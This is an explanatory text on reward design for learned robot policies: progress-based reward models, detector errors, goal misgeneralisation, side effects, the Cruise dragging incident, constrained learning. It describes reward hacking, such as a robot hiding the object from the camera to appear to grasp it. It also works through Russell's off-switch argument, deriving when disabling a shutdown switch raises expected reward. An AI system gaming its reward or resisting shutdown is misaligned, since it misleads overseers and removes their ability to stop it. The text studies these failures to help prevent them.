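The network learns from recordings of people folding shirts by remote control, and each frame needs a label for progress. The simplest label is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, so the middle frame always counts as 50%. This works badly because some shirts take much longer to flatten than others. Chen and colleagues point out that the same fully flattened shirt could get any label from 20% to 80%.

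They instead had people mark where each stage began and ended, and calculated the average share of the time that each stage took. The label for a frame in stage k is

y = P + α_k τ

where P is the total share of the earlier stages, α_k is the share of stage k, and τ rises from 0 to 1 during the stage. If the four stages take 5%, 50%, 35% and 10% of the time on average, a shirt halfway through folding gets 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.725, however long it took to flatten.

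These labels measure how long the steps typically take, not how much the owner values them. In this example, a flat shirt counts as 55% complete even though none of the folding has been done.

### How a detector's mistakes become reward

Without a simulator's exact record, a robot has to infer from sensor readings whether it is holding a cup, and each reading can mislead. The hand may hide the cup from the camera. If the fingers stop before closing fully, they are holding something, but it might be the kettle's handle. If they close on a single layer of a cotton shirt, they stop almost where they would if they had missed it.

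Suppose a detector recognises every successful grasp but also scores 5% of failed grasps as successes. The share of rewards that go to failures depends on how often the robot already succeeds. These are the results for 1,000 attempts.

| Real success rate | Rewards for real grasps | Rewards for failures | Share going to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
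| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |

A beginner therefore gets most of its rewards for failing. This would do limited harm if the mistakes were random. A robot that really succeeds with probability p would earn an average of

p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.95p

per attempt. That still rises with p, so grasping the cup remains the best policy and the robot just learns it more slowly.

Detectors tend to make mistakes in particular situations, though. Suppose all the false successes come from one movement, closing the hand between the camera and the cup. If the robot can do this in 95% of attempts but can grasp the cup in only 60%, the false grasp earns 0.95 on average and the real one 0.60, so training will favour the false one. Once the robot has learned it, the detector is wrong about 95% of the robot's failures, despite an error rate of 5% on the original recordings.

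OpenAI described a case like this in 2017. People judged short videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the videos served as the detector, and they were misled because they saw only one viewpoint.

A second sensor can help if it fails in different situations from the first. The position of the fingers would have exposed the false grasp of the cup, since there was nothing between them, but it would be much less useful for the shirt.

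The harm also depends on how freely the robot can find the detector's mistakes during training. The robot is unlikely to discover a trick that nobody demonstrated if the reward is used only to sort recordings of people, but if the reward scores the robot's own attempts, it can find one by accident and then practise it.

### Choosing which moments to imitate

Chen and colleagues used their reward model mainly to weight training data. They had 200 hours of recordings of people folding shirts with a pair of robot arms, some of them clumsy. In ordinary imitation learning, the policy learns to copy every recorded action equally. Chen and colleagues instead weighted each short stretch of a recording by how much the model's estimate of progress rose during it. Stretches in which the estimate fell got no weight, those with a large rise got full weight, and the weight increased steadily in between.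 The policy therefore learns from moments when the operator smooths out a sleeve, but not from moments when the operator drops it.

They compared this with equal weights, a 20-hour selection of the quickest recordings, and weights from an earlier reward model. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) designed that model to take instructions in words, so that a robot could learn variations on a task without new demonstrations. They report a fivefold improvement in a real two-armed robot's policies.

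All four policies started from π0, an existing general-purpose robot policy. Each policy attempted each task 12 times, with a time limit of three minutes for a flat shirt and five for a crumpled one.

| Training recordings | Successes from flat | Successes from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Quickest 20 hours, equal weights | 7 | 0 |
| All 200 hours, ReWiND weights | 6 | 3 |
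| All 200 hours, SARM weights | 10 | 8 |

With only 12 attempts, the difference between ten and seven successes could easily be luck, and even eight against three is not conclusive. But eight against none is very unlikely to be luck, so the weights clearly helped with crumpled shirts, where the robot has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to fold.

The team also tested the reward models on 36 recordings of a robot's own attempts to fold shirts, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. Another model, VLC, classified all 12 successes correctly but none of the other 24, because it rated them far too highly. For taking dishes out of a rack, SARM's lead was smaller, at 30 to 28, and it missed two of the 12 successes while ReWiND missed none.

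Demonstrations show almost nothing but progress, so a model can do well on them by estimating how much time has passed. ReWiND and SARM therefore add frames in reverse order during training, which look like a task coming undone. Without these frames, SARM had a slightly lower error on human demonstrations, the standard measure, but classified only 30 of the 36 shirt attempts correctly, so a low error on demonstrations is poor evidence that a model will detect a dropped shirt.

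### Turning failures into successes, and successes into failures

A designer who doesn't trust detectors to recognize each stage of a task can reward only the final result. The reward is then sparse, and an untrained robot may never earn it. Hindsight Experience Replay, a method from 2017, lets the robot learn from failed attempts. Suppose the instruction was to put the cup on the left of the table and the robot put it on the right. The program stores the attempt once as a failure to reach the left and again as a success at reaching the right. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, it learns from the second copy how to put a cup on the right, which is a first step towards learning to put it anywhere on the table.

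Relabelling removes the need for rewards for intermediate steps, but it still requires knowing where the cup ended up. It also doesn't help when the robot never touches the cup, because the only goal the robot achieved was leaving the cup where it was. The method suits tasks in which many different results could be what someone wants. It suits folding a shirt less well, because relabelling a failed attempt teaches the robot to reproduce the same bad fold.

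In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) reversed this idea to train a model that evaluates a robot's work rather than one that controls the robot. Large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so a model trained on them sees few failures. The team therefore paired the same videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a success if that was the instruction, partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. They also cut some successful videos short to make examples of unfinished work.

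The judge scores a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers trained two versions of it on about 45,000 examples. They then compared these with 20 other models that take images and text, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,831 examples that people had checked.

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
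| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, smallest version | 1.61 |

A program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if the correct scores were evenly spread. The error of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically on robotics data, would be only about a quarter lower. Without the altered examples, the error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

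### A closed drawer with full marks

An average error doesn't show whether a model is too generous or too strict. Lee and colleagues give examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one attempt to open a drawer, the gripper missed the handle and fell to one side, leaving the drawer closed, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, the model generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. The model also gave a 5 when a robot that had to put a toy monkey on a towel only held it above the towel. In another drawer attempt, the drawer opened, but the model gave a score of 2.

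The hovering monkey resembles the hand in front of the camera, except that the robot didn't need to learn a trick to get the reward, because holding the toy over the towel is a normal step in putting it down. If that step already earns the full reward, letting go earns the robot nothing more.

The team then let a real robot arm practise with each kind of score. They started with a policy learned by imitation and trained it for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, on each of two tasks that were new to it. These are the success rates over 20 final attempts.

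| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The reward model that was more accurate on the benchmark also produced the better policy. In a separate test in simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it. The training on the real arm probably understates the harm a bad reward can do, because the method only adjusted the random input from which the original policy generated its movements. The robot was therefore mostly choosing among movements it could already make.

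In the simulated tests, rewarding partial progress also worked better when a model gave the score. The robot learned almost as well from a model trained to score attempts from 1 to 5 as from the simulator's exact reward, but much less well from a model trained to answer only yes or no. One possible reason is that a wrong yes-or-no answer always changes the reward by its full amount, whereas a score of 4 instead of 5 is a small error.

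### Progress as a potential

A score at the end of an attempt gives little guidance about which of several hundred movements caused a failure. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to compare two moments in a task and estimate the change in progress between them. They used about 3,400 hours of training data from robots, simulations and people at work.

The model measures a step forward as a share of the progress that remains, and a step back as a share of the progress already made. Going from 60% to 80% covers half of the remaining distance, so it counts as +0.5. Dropping from 60% to 30% loses half of the robot's progress, so it counts as −0.5. The total progress computed from these estimates therefore always stays between 0% and 100%.

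Adding up many small estimates still lets errors accumulate, so the program makes two more estimates at every moment, one based on the starting images and one on images of the finished task. It averages all three. Using only one of them reduced the robot's success rate by 15 to 22.5 percentage points in tests on three real tasks. The team also proposes an optional check for unfamiliar situations, where the estimates from the start and the finish tend to disagree. The more they disagree, the less the program changes its record of progress, which makes a sudden false reward less likely.

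The estimated progress then serves as a potential for shaping the reward, and the robot earns a further 1 for finishing the task. When Tan and colleagues tested a version without potential-based shaping, the success rate fell from 85% to 41%, and the robot stopped once it reached a state that was good enough.

The simple reward they describe is just the change in progress, without the discount factor. That omission changes each bonus only slightly, so it is unlikely to explain such a large drop by itself. But the simple reward also includes nothing extra for finishing. Suppose a shirt is at 90%, and a final tuck completes it with a probability of 80% but otherwise undoes it to 40%. The average change from trying is

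0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.02

so the robot does better to leave the shirt as it is. With a reward of 1 for finishing, the same attempt is worth about 0.78. If the simpler version had no such reward, this may have mattered more than the exact form of the bonus.

The way the robot earns the task reward also has a weakness. To avoid having a person watch every attempt, the program treats the task as finished once the estimated progress reaches 95%. It therefore relies on the same model both for the hints and for deciding whether the robot has succeeded. If the model's estimate wrongly indicates success, shaping can't correct the error, and the robot keeps the reward.

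The model correctly classified 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding a shirt and clearing a desk as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. The model's accuracy fell to 83.9% when it had only one camera view. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with single views to the hand covering the object, as in the 2017 example. Their robot has cameras on its wrists as well as beside the table, so one view can often show what another can't.

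On eight real tasks, including insertion, folding and assembly, the average success rate was 9.8% after imitating 50 demonstrations and 95.2% after practice with this reward. Practice with a sparse reward and a different training method reached 68%. In simulation, the same comparison gave nearly equal success rates, 81% and 79.9%, but the progress reward needed about 30% fewer attempts to reach most of its final success rate.

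In more detailed results for three of the tasks, imitation alone succeeded in 20 of 60 attempts, and the policy succeeded in 58 of 60 after practice. When the researchers changed the objects, the layout or the background, the practised policy succeeded in 149 of 180 attempts and the imitating one in 27. The gain from practice is large in both sets of results, but their figures for imitation are hard to reconcile. If these three tasks were among the eight, they alone would have brought the average to 12.5%, so the conditions probably differed.

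### Letting people decide what counts as success

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence in which a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and a network learns to estimate progress during the attempt. Each step gets a reward of −1 except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed.

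The network, called a value function, looks at the current images and the instruction and predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this is roughly the number of steps left, with a minus sign. The team scales the predictions for each task to lie between −1 and 0. A difference between two predictions can then show whether the robot's last few actions helped:

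A = rewards received + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the longest attempts at folding a shirt last 200 seconds, so each second subtracts 1/200, or 0.005, on the scaled measure. If the prediction rises from −0.50 to −0.48 in one second, the robot has made four seconds' worth of progress, and A is 0.02 − 0.005 = +0.015. If a sleeve comes loose and the prediction instead falls from −0.50 to −0.53 in that second, A is −0.03 − 0.005 = −0.035.

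Training pairs each action with a short text that labels its advantage, A, as positive or negative relative to a threshold for that task, rather than giving the policy these numbers as a reward in the usual way. If a person took over to correct the robot, the corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to produce both kinds of action, and when it does the task for real, the label is always positive.

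This arrangement is harder to exploit than a reward model that also decides when the task is finished. If the value function overrates a shirt that merely looks folded, a person still labels the attempt a failure. The team then retrains the value function on the robot's new attempts, including that failure, so its prediction for similar shirts should fall. However, someone has to label every attempt.

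The robot had two arms, with a camera on each and a third camera between them. It folded clothes, made espresso with a professional machine and assembled cardboard boxes. For the most difficult clothes and for espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. Success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the most difficult clothes.

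In each round of practice on boxes, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which a person could step in. Its output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second.

In one test, the policy kept folding an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers then labelled only shirts folded with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Changing what counted as success was enough to correct this fault because a person could see which way the collar faced.

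### Stages that several tasks share

SARM needs a separate list of stages for each task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced these lists with 21 basic actions that recur across household tasks, such as pushing, pulling and pouring. One network identifies the current action, and its output selects the parts of a second network that estimate the remaining distance to the goal, because progress in pouring looks very different from progress in folding. The 21 actions covered more than 90% of the working time in recordings of 100 tasks, and a spare category covers the rest.

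On ten tasks, the new model had a much lower error than general-purpose models, whose estimates again tended to be too optimistic. Removing the network that identifies the action raised the average squared error from 0.020 to 0.034. Training on unusual tasks also improved the estimates for common ones, such as folding cloth.

The team then used the model to improve a robot's policy through practice. They first trained the policy by imitation, had people annotate about 100 of its attempts, and used the annotations to correct the reward model. The robot then practised and the model scored its attempts, with no further labels from people. The success rate rose from 58% to 100% for folding shorts and from 50% to 90% for cleaning a whiteboard.

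Two features limit how far the robot can exploit the scores it receives. The policy learns only small changes to the movements it learned by imitation, and a strong penalty discourages larger ones. Training also includes a separate reward for the outcome of the whole attempt. But people annotated attempts by the weakest version of the policy, so the scoring model's training examples don't include new ways a better policy may fail, such as folding the shorts neatly but inside out.

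The model scored 0.667 on a scale from −1 to 1 for judging attempts to clean the whiteboard. If this scale works as it did for the original SARM, the model misjudged about one attempt in six.

### Feeding and dressing a person

A robot can fold a shirt at any time, but when it helps someone eat or dress, the right sub-goal depends on what the person wants at that moment, which the camera may not show. The same image of a spoon in front of the mouth can show progress if the person is ready for another bite, or a mistake if they are still chewing or about to speak.

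Suppose a feeding robot earns a reward for moving the spoon closer whenever the person's mouth is open. If the person opens their mouth 30 times to eat and 70 times to talk during a meal, the robot will interrupt them 70 times and earn a reward each time. The reward would be wrong even if the robot detected open mouths perfectly, because it doesn't distinguish opening the mouth to eat from opening it to talk.

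Rewards for speed create a similar problem. The reward Amin and colleagues used for folding and making espresso subtracts 1 at each step, so at 50 steps a second, waiting ten seconds for someone to swallow would reduce the total reward by 500. A designer could suspend this penalty while the robot waits for a person, much as Gigaflow's designers removed the penalty for delay whenever a car was standing still.

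The order of the stages can also vary. SARM's team discarded any recording that lacked one of the listed stages, which is reasonable when every shirt needs the same steps. A person getting dressed may want the left arm in first because the right shoulder is sore, or may decide halfway through not to wear the jacket. If a robot has learned that progress always means more of the jacket on the person, it will treat taking the jacket off as failure. A sleeve also hides the arm inside it, so the robot can't see what it has to measure.

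One solution is to make the person's answer part of the task. The robot offers a spoonful and waits for a nod, a word or the press of a button. If an accepted offer earns 1 and a refused one costs c, offering is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is greater than

c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for an unwanted offer, the robot should offer when it is at least 50% sure that the person wants more. With a penalty of 4, it should wait until it is 80% sure. With no penalty, it would offer constantly. The right penalty differs between people, and someone who was hungry at the start of the meal may want fewer offers near the end. The designer can't account for these differences with a single penalty set in advance.

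Current benchmarks for reward models test whether a robot did what the instruction described, but not whether the person still wanted it. RoboReward's test set, for instance, includes 19 recordings of EDAN, a wheelchair-mounted arm that people with physical disabilities control with signals from their muscles. GPT-5 mini's scores for how well the arm followed its instructions were off by only three points in total, and the larger RoboReward model's were off by nine.

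### What a trained robot does by itself

A robot that works without help after training may have needed a great deal of help during training. Amin and colleagues report that their robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and made espresso for 13 hours. Physical Intelligence also used it to assemble boxes for packaging in a factory.

These are a company's own accounts of its system, and a long run can still include mistakes. In the espresso tests, each attempt had a limit of 200 seconds. A robot that used the full time would make 18 attempts an hour, so with a 90% success rate it would fail once or twice an hour, and a failure could be spilled coffee.

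Practice still depended on people. Amin and colleagues needed them to label results, step in during some attempts and put everything back for the next one. Tan and colleagues replaced most of the labelling with a model but kept a person involved, and SARM2's team needed people to annotate attempts once for each new task. Someone in a laboratory can crumple a shirt and put it back in the box 600 times, but a household is unlikely to do the same, so the robot will have to do most of its practice before it arrives or learn from the household's own laundry.

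## How a rewarded sub-goal can cause harm in the real world

An agent that circles for bonuses, or drives around the end of a stop line to avoid a penalty, is exploiting a badly written reward. But an agent can also cause harm when the reward correctly scores the task. It may learn to pursue a step for its own sake, or damage something the reward doesn't cover. A step that is usually sensible may be dangerous in an unusual situation. Some researchers also argue that a capable enough agent would adopt sub-goals nobody gave it, such as preventing people from switching it off.

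### Collecting keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it was already carrying.

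The agent stayed competent in the new mazes but pursued something other than the intended goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. This differs from reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a faulty reward, because here the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

In the training mazes, an agent that sought keys would have behaved almost identically to one that sought chests, so the reward barely distinguished them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because that goal is less sparse. Including some mazes with spare keys would have helped, but perhaps only slowly, because at the discount factor they used, 0.999, a 50-step detour to collect useless keys reduces the value of the last chest by only about 5%.

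The agent behaved as if someone had added a sub-goal bonus for keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the unintended goal this way, as a reward for collecting keys as well as chests. Some of its mazes have three keys and ten chests, and some have ten keys and three chests, so the agent can open at most three chests in either. If each key and each chest were worth 1, an agent could collect at most 6 in the first kind of maze, with 3 from chests, and at most 13 in the second, with 10 from keys.

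Adding a real bonus for keys would presumably strengthen the habit of seeking them, though Langosco and colleagues did not test this. Making the bonus potential-based might not help, because a policy that seeks keys is already close to optimal in the training mazes.

The experiment provides limited evidence. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many useless keys the agent collected or how many chests it left closed. Its average return was much lower in the test mazes, but some of that difference may come from the mazes themselves. The researchers infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, and acknowledge that another goal might explain the same behaviour.

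### What variation in training can fix

In another of their experiments, the researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level in a platform game. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level.

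The original agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin's position never varied. A household robot could have the same problem. Its designer might randomise the friction, the lighting and the shape of the cup, but always put the cup in a closed cupboard. The robot might then learn to open cupboards, and keep opening them even when the cup is on the table.

Inspecting the trained network may not reveal the problem. The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. In the coin game, the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned to move right, and the critic's estimates did not reveal this.

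Removing a bonus before the end of training may not remove the goal it taught. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. For 96 of them, the target changed halfway through training. When then given a choice between two objects, agents still favoured the colour or shape of their first target, even when the second target had neither. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the second target's other feature.

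Many robots train in similar stages, for example first with a bonus and then without it. However, each stage of training in these mazes lasted only three million steps, and longer training without the first target might have weakened its effect.

### The wrong book and the wrong instruction

The closest tests on physical robots involve policies that learned by imitation, without a reward. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually appeared against a white background. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

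Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained the general-purpose policy π0 with one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second filmed from another. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to choose the task by camera angle.

In both cases, a real robot skilfully did the wrong thing because of a coincidence in its training. Neither robot was pursuing an intermediate step for its own sake, so the evidence for that failure still comes from games. A varied training environment and a step that usually accompanies success produced the failure there, and both conditions are common in household tasks.

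### A vase the reward leaves out

A robot can also do damage while pursuing the right goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

A small saving in time is enough to make a robot break a vase. Suppose moving a box earns 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the direct route takes ten steps while the route around the vase takes twelve. The direct route returns 0.904 and the other 0.886, so the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.018. A penalty of 0.02 for breaking it would change the robot's choice, but the designer has to think of the vase in advance, along with everything else in the room, such as a cat or wet paint.

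A sub-goal bonus does not fill such gaps. A robot rewarded for grasping a cup gets the same bonus whether or not it knocks over a glass while reaching for it. Similarly, Go-Explore's simulated arm earned its full reward even when it threw the object onto the shelf.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, where a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. It also describes a common proposal to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. At the time, the approach had shown promise only on toy problems.

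Evidence from real homes is mostly anecdotal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. It was doing the job it was bought for, but its measure of a clean floor evidently didn't account for faeces. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot had learned from a reward, so the case illustrates how an incomplete objective can cause a mess but isn't evidence of how often reward learning causes one.

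### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published its lawyers' investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent in a filing with California's utilities regulator.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the taxi's lane. Exponent worked out the following sequence, with times measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

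| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

During the second movement, the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

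Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after the most serious collisions, and to move to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after others. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and the car pulled over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had reached this sub-goal before it moved. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software treated the position as unsuitable. The car finally stopped because her body was holding back one of the wheels and the software responded to what appeared to be a fault, not because it recognised a person.

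Engineers designed this manoeuvre rather than having the car learn it from a reward. The collision is therefore evidence about how a system selects sub-goals, but not direct evidence about reward learning. The analysis is also limited because the company's side commissioned it, the public version has many passages blacked out, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

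A learned policy could still make the same mistake. Suppose a designer gives a car a reward of 1 for leaving the traffic lane after a minor collision and a penalty of 500 for moving with a person underneath. If a person is underneath in one of every 1,000 collisions that the car classifies as minor, pulling over earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Staying put earns 0, so the best policy is to pull over every time. With a penalty of 2,000, pulling over averages −1, and the best policy is never to pull over. No penalty can make the car choose correctly in both cases if its sensors can't tell them apart.

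### Fetching coffee and the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so staying switched on becomes a sub-goal, although nobody rewarded it. The same reasoning seems to apply to almost any task.

Suppose there is a probability q that someone will switch the robot off before it finishes, and that disabling the switch would take k steps. Delivering the coffee earns R after n steps, and an interrupted attempt earns nothing. The robot's expected return is (1 − q)γⁿR if it leaves the switch alone and γⁿ⁺ᵏR if it disables it first. Disabling the switch is better when

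q > 1 − γᵏ

The result does not depend on R, the value of the task, so the argument covers many tasks. If disabling the switch takes five steps, doing so increases the robot's expected discounted reward when q is above about 5% at a discount factor of 0.99, and above about 0.5% at 0.999. A robot that gives more weight to later rewards therefore has an incentive to disable the switch at lower values of q.

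However, the argument holds only if several conditions are met. Being off must earn the robot less than carrying on, which depends on the reward. If a robot loses 1 at every step and has 200 steps left, an early shutdown saves it 200, unless the designer counts the interrupted attempt as a failure. The robot must also be able to affect the switch or the person reaching for it, and it must connect the switch with the lost reward, through prediction or experience. Finally, interfering must not lose the robot more than it gains. It could lose more if the reward penalised interference, or if the robot treated a person's wish to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

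Present driving and household policies may not meet these conditions. Gigaflow's network has no memory, controls only the movement of a car, and was trained in a simulator where nobody could switch it off. A policy trained to imitate people folding shirts has no examples of anyone struggling over an off switch. Langosco and colleagues mention that an AI system might prevent its operators from shutting it down, but they raise this as a concern about highly advanced systems and did not test it in their experiments.

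This reply is weaker for a robot that keeps learning at home. Suppose its owners press a stop button whenever it gets near the cat, and each interrupted attempt earns nothing. The robot would earn more on attempts when it happened to be out of reach, so training would favour staying out of reach, even if the robot didn't know what the button does. A robot that took its plans from a general-purpose language model might meet the conditions more directly, since such a model can describe what an off switch is for.

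Household robot policies already have a simpler problem, which is that they act when nobody has asked them to. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six robot policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. When the instruction was empty, all six policies started moving in every episode. Five went on to complete a task nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. The researchers also gave impossible instructions to two of the policies, which completed some other task in 61% to 73% of episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six.

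The cause is probably the training data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contained no examples of waiting. According to Jang and colleagues, such policies have no explicit representation of what they are about to do or whether to start. A policy like this is unlikely to be protecting a plan, which supports the reply to Russell's argument. But a robot that starts moving without a request can still hurt someone whose hand is in the drawer. The study covered only simulated robots and did not test whether they would stop on command.

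### The cost in a game and in the world

Restarting a game undoes all of these failures, and a game has no bystanders to hurt. On a street or in a home, the harm depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | Can people undo it? | Who else is at risk? | What would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a step for its own sake | Often, if they notice early | Anyone in the robot's way | Unnecessary actions, or a falling score |
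| Damaging what the reward leaves out | Not a broken vase or an injury | Anyone sharing the space | Only a measure separate from the reward |
| A sensible step in the wrong situation | Not an injury | Other road users, or people in the home | Records from the sensors |
| Resisting the off switch | Only by some other means | Anyone relying on the switch | Perhaps nothing until someone presses it |

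Some of these failures are easy to detect in games because they lower the agent's return, as happened with the agent that collected useless keys. But a household robot with a frozen policy may have nothing measuring its return, so its owner would have to notice the strange behaviour. Side effects are hard to detect even in a game, because a score that doesn't count the vase is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

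After the San Francisco collision, Cruise took more than six hours to establish what its car had done. The crash happened at 9:29 p.m. At 12:16 a.m., staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had examined the car's data sent the first company-wide message about the dragging. At least one contractor at the scene had seen signs of it much earlier. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, saying that the company had not told it about the car's second movement.

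The company said this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so there had been little warning from ordinary driving.

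## Putting limits on sub-goals: constraints, shields and ranked rules

If a designer subtracts a collision penalty from a reward for progress, enough progress can always make up for a collision. A larger penalty only raises the amount of progress needed. To prevent this trade-off, designers can limit the harm a policy may cause on average, check each action before the machine carries it out, or rank the rules so that progress matters only when choosing between equally safe options.

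### A limit on average cost

In constrained learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. For a car, the cost might be 1 for hitting something and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J_R(π), among those that satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C is the expected total cost and d is a limit chosen by the designer. Knox and colleagues' test starts with a crash penalty and works out the crash rate it would tolerate. Here the designer sets the tolerable rate, and training finds the penalty.

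The usual method combines the return and the cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and changing the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α sets the size of each change. While the policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive and λ keeps rising, which makes costly behaviour less and less worthwhile. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls again.

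An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first, but only the second is within the limit. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.4 per update while the agent uses the first policy. The second policy becomes better once λ passes 20/7, or about 2.86, which happens at the eighth update. Its cost is below the limit, so λ then falls by 0.3 per update, and after two updates the agent returns to the first policy. The agent keeps switching indefinitely, and its average cost settles at 8, although it exceeds the limit about 43% of the time.

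Real policies can change gradually and may settle near the limit, but they often exceed it during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that a standard Lagrangian method was over the limit about 90% of the time while training on CarButton, a simulated task. The paper's method reduced this to about 50%. Such violations matter most when a robot is still learning in a real kitchen.

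A policy can meet the limit and still cause rare disasters, because the limit applies to the average. Suppose the limit is an average harm score of 1 per trip. A car that scrapes the kerb on every trip, scoring 1 each time, meets this limit, and so does a car that drives perfectly for 999 trips and then causes an accident that scores 1,000.

The designer could set a much lower limit, but training has to estimate J_C from a sample of attempts. If the limit is one crash in a million trips and the car crashes once in 100,000, then 99% of batches of 1,000 trips will contain no crash. λ will therefore fall slightly in nearly every update, even though the car crashes ten times as often as the limit allows.

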